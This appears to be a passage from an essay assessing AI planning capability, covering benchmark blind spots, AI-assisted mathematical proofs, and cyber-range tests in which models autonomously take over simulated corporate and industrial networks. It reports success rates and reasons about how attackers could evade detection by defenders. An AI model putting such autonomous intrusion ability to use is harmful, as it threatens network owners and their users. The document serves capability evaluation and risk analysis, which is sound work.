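Bengio and colleagues describe two findings in which tests missed failures of this kind. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models. In the other, researchers examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Neither study tested planning, but the same problem will arise with plans that have to persuade, instruct or reassure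 people.

These errors affect different plans, so they do not cancel out. The same model could be more dangerous than its puzzle scores suggest when a chemist asks it for one missing fact, and less dangerous when a political party asks it for a ten-year strategy.

### What do the mathematical results of 2026 add?

Mathematics provides evidence of search ability from outside planning tests. A formal proof has the same structure as a plan. It starts from accepted statements, each step must follow a rule, and the last line is the theorem. There are usually far too many possible next steps for a prover to find a proof by trying them blindly.

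By the time of Bengio and colleagues' review, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Later in 2026, AI systems settled problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved, again with the help of AI.

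Retrieval alone poorly explains such results, because the training text could not have contained the answers. A test score averages over attempts, while a proof shows the best attempt, however many there were, so one remarkable success outweighs a hundred ordinary failures as evidence about whether the score is an upper limit.

However, selection by a verifier helps far more in mathematics than in real-world planning, because most real-world plans lack the exact checkers that proofs have. A counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case, since anyone can confirm it by calculation without following the search that found it.

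Richard Ngo had guessed that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without most of its successful plans being dangerous. If he was right, the proof undermines the reassuring claim that AI systems are weak at search, but it doesn't show that their plans for the world are dangerous.

### Tests in consequential domains

A more direct test gives the model a long task in a field where success would matter. The AI Security Institute does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The hardest is Zero Energy, which the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security and no deliberately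 planted way in.

The table combines the institute's figures with figures from two other sources. The Decoder reported the figures for the first Mythos Preview test, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported those for Zero Energy.

| Model | Range | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
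| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed The Last Ones until April 2026. By December, two models were solving Zero Energy, a much harder range, every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he and his colleagues had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

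These results also weaken the earlier case for low risk. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs lasted a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4, without human help. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. In February, Bengio and colleagues had described agents that failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles. In this field, that description was out of date in less than a year. The results also contradict Saba's fourth step, because the models used experiments to find out what was true and then used the answers to decide what to do next.

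Other tests of the same models show a smaller improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on a set of multi-step attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% between the same two models. These results are compatible because the average covers scenarios of many difficulties, while a single range has only one. An improving model can go from always failing at that difficulty to always succeeding while its average only doubles. Treating an average as a ceiling may therefore give little warning before a particular dangerous task becomes easy.

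In Irregular's test on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. The failure on elite challenges is better evidence of a limit than a low Blocksworld score would be, because the tasks are close to the harm in question. However, it comes from one set of attempts with one budget.

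The cyber ranges test what agents can do rather than the plans they can write. An agent that had to write out the whole attack in advance would probably fail, because nobody outside the network knows enough to write such a plan. Agents could therefore score perfectly on Zero Energy even if there were a low limit on what their written plans could do, and that limit would give the network's owner little protection.

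Conditions in the test favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its safeguards against hacking were off. Turning off the safeguards makes sense for testers who want to measure the most a model can do, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the public could do with the released version. The other two conditions make real attacks look easier than they are. The AI Security Institute has made a similar point about its earlier ranges, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

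A small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a defender who could stop the attack, an attacker that never made a technical mistake would succeed only 19% of the time. But the attacker can try other victims. If the attempts were independent, it would get into at least one of ten similar companies 88% of the time. An attacker targeting a single government can't switch to another victim, and that government's defenders would learn from the first attempt.
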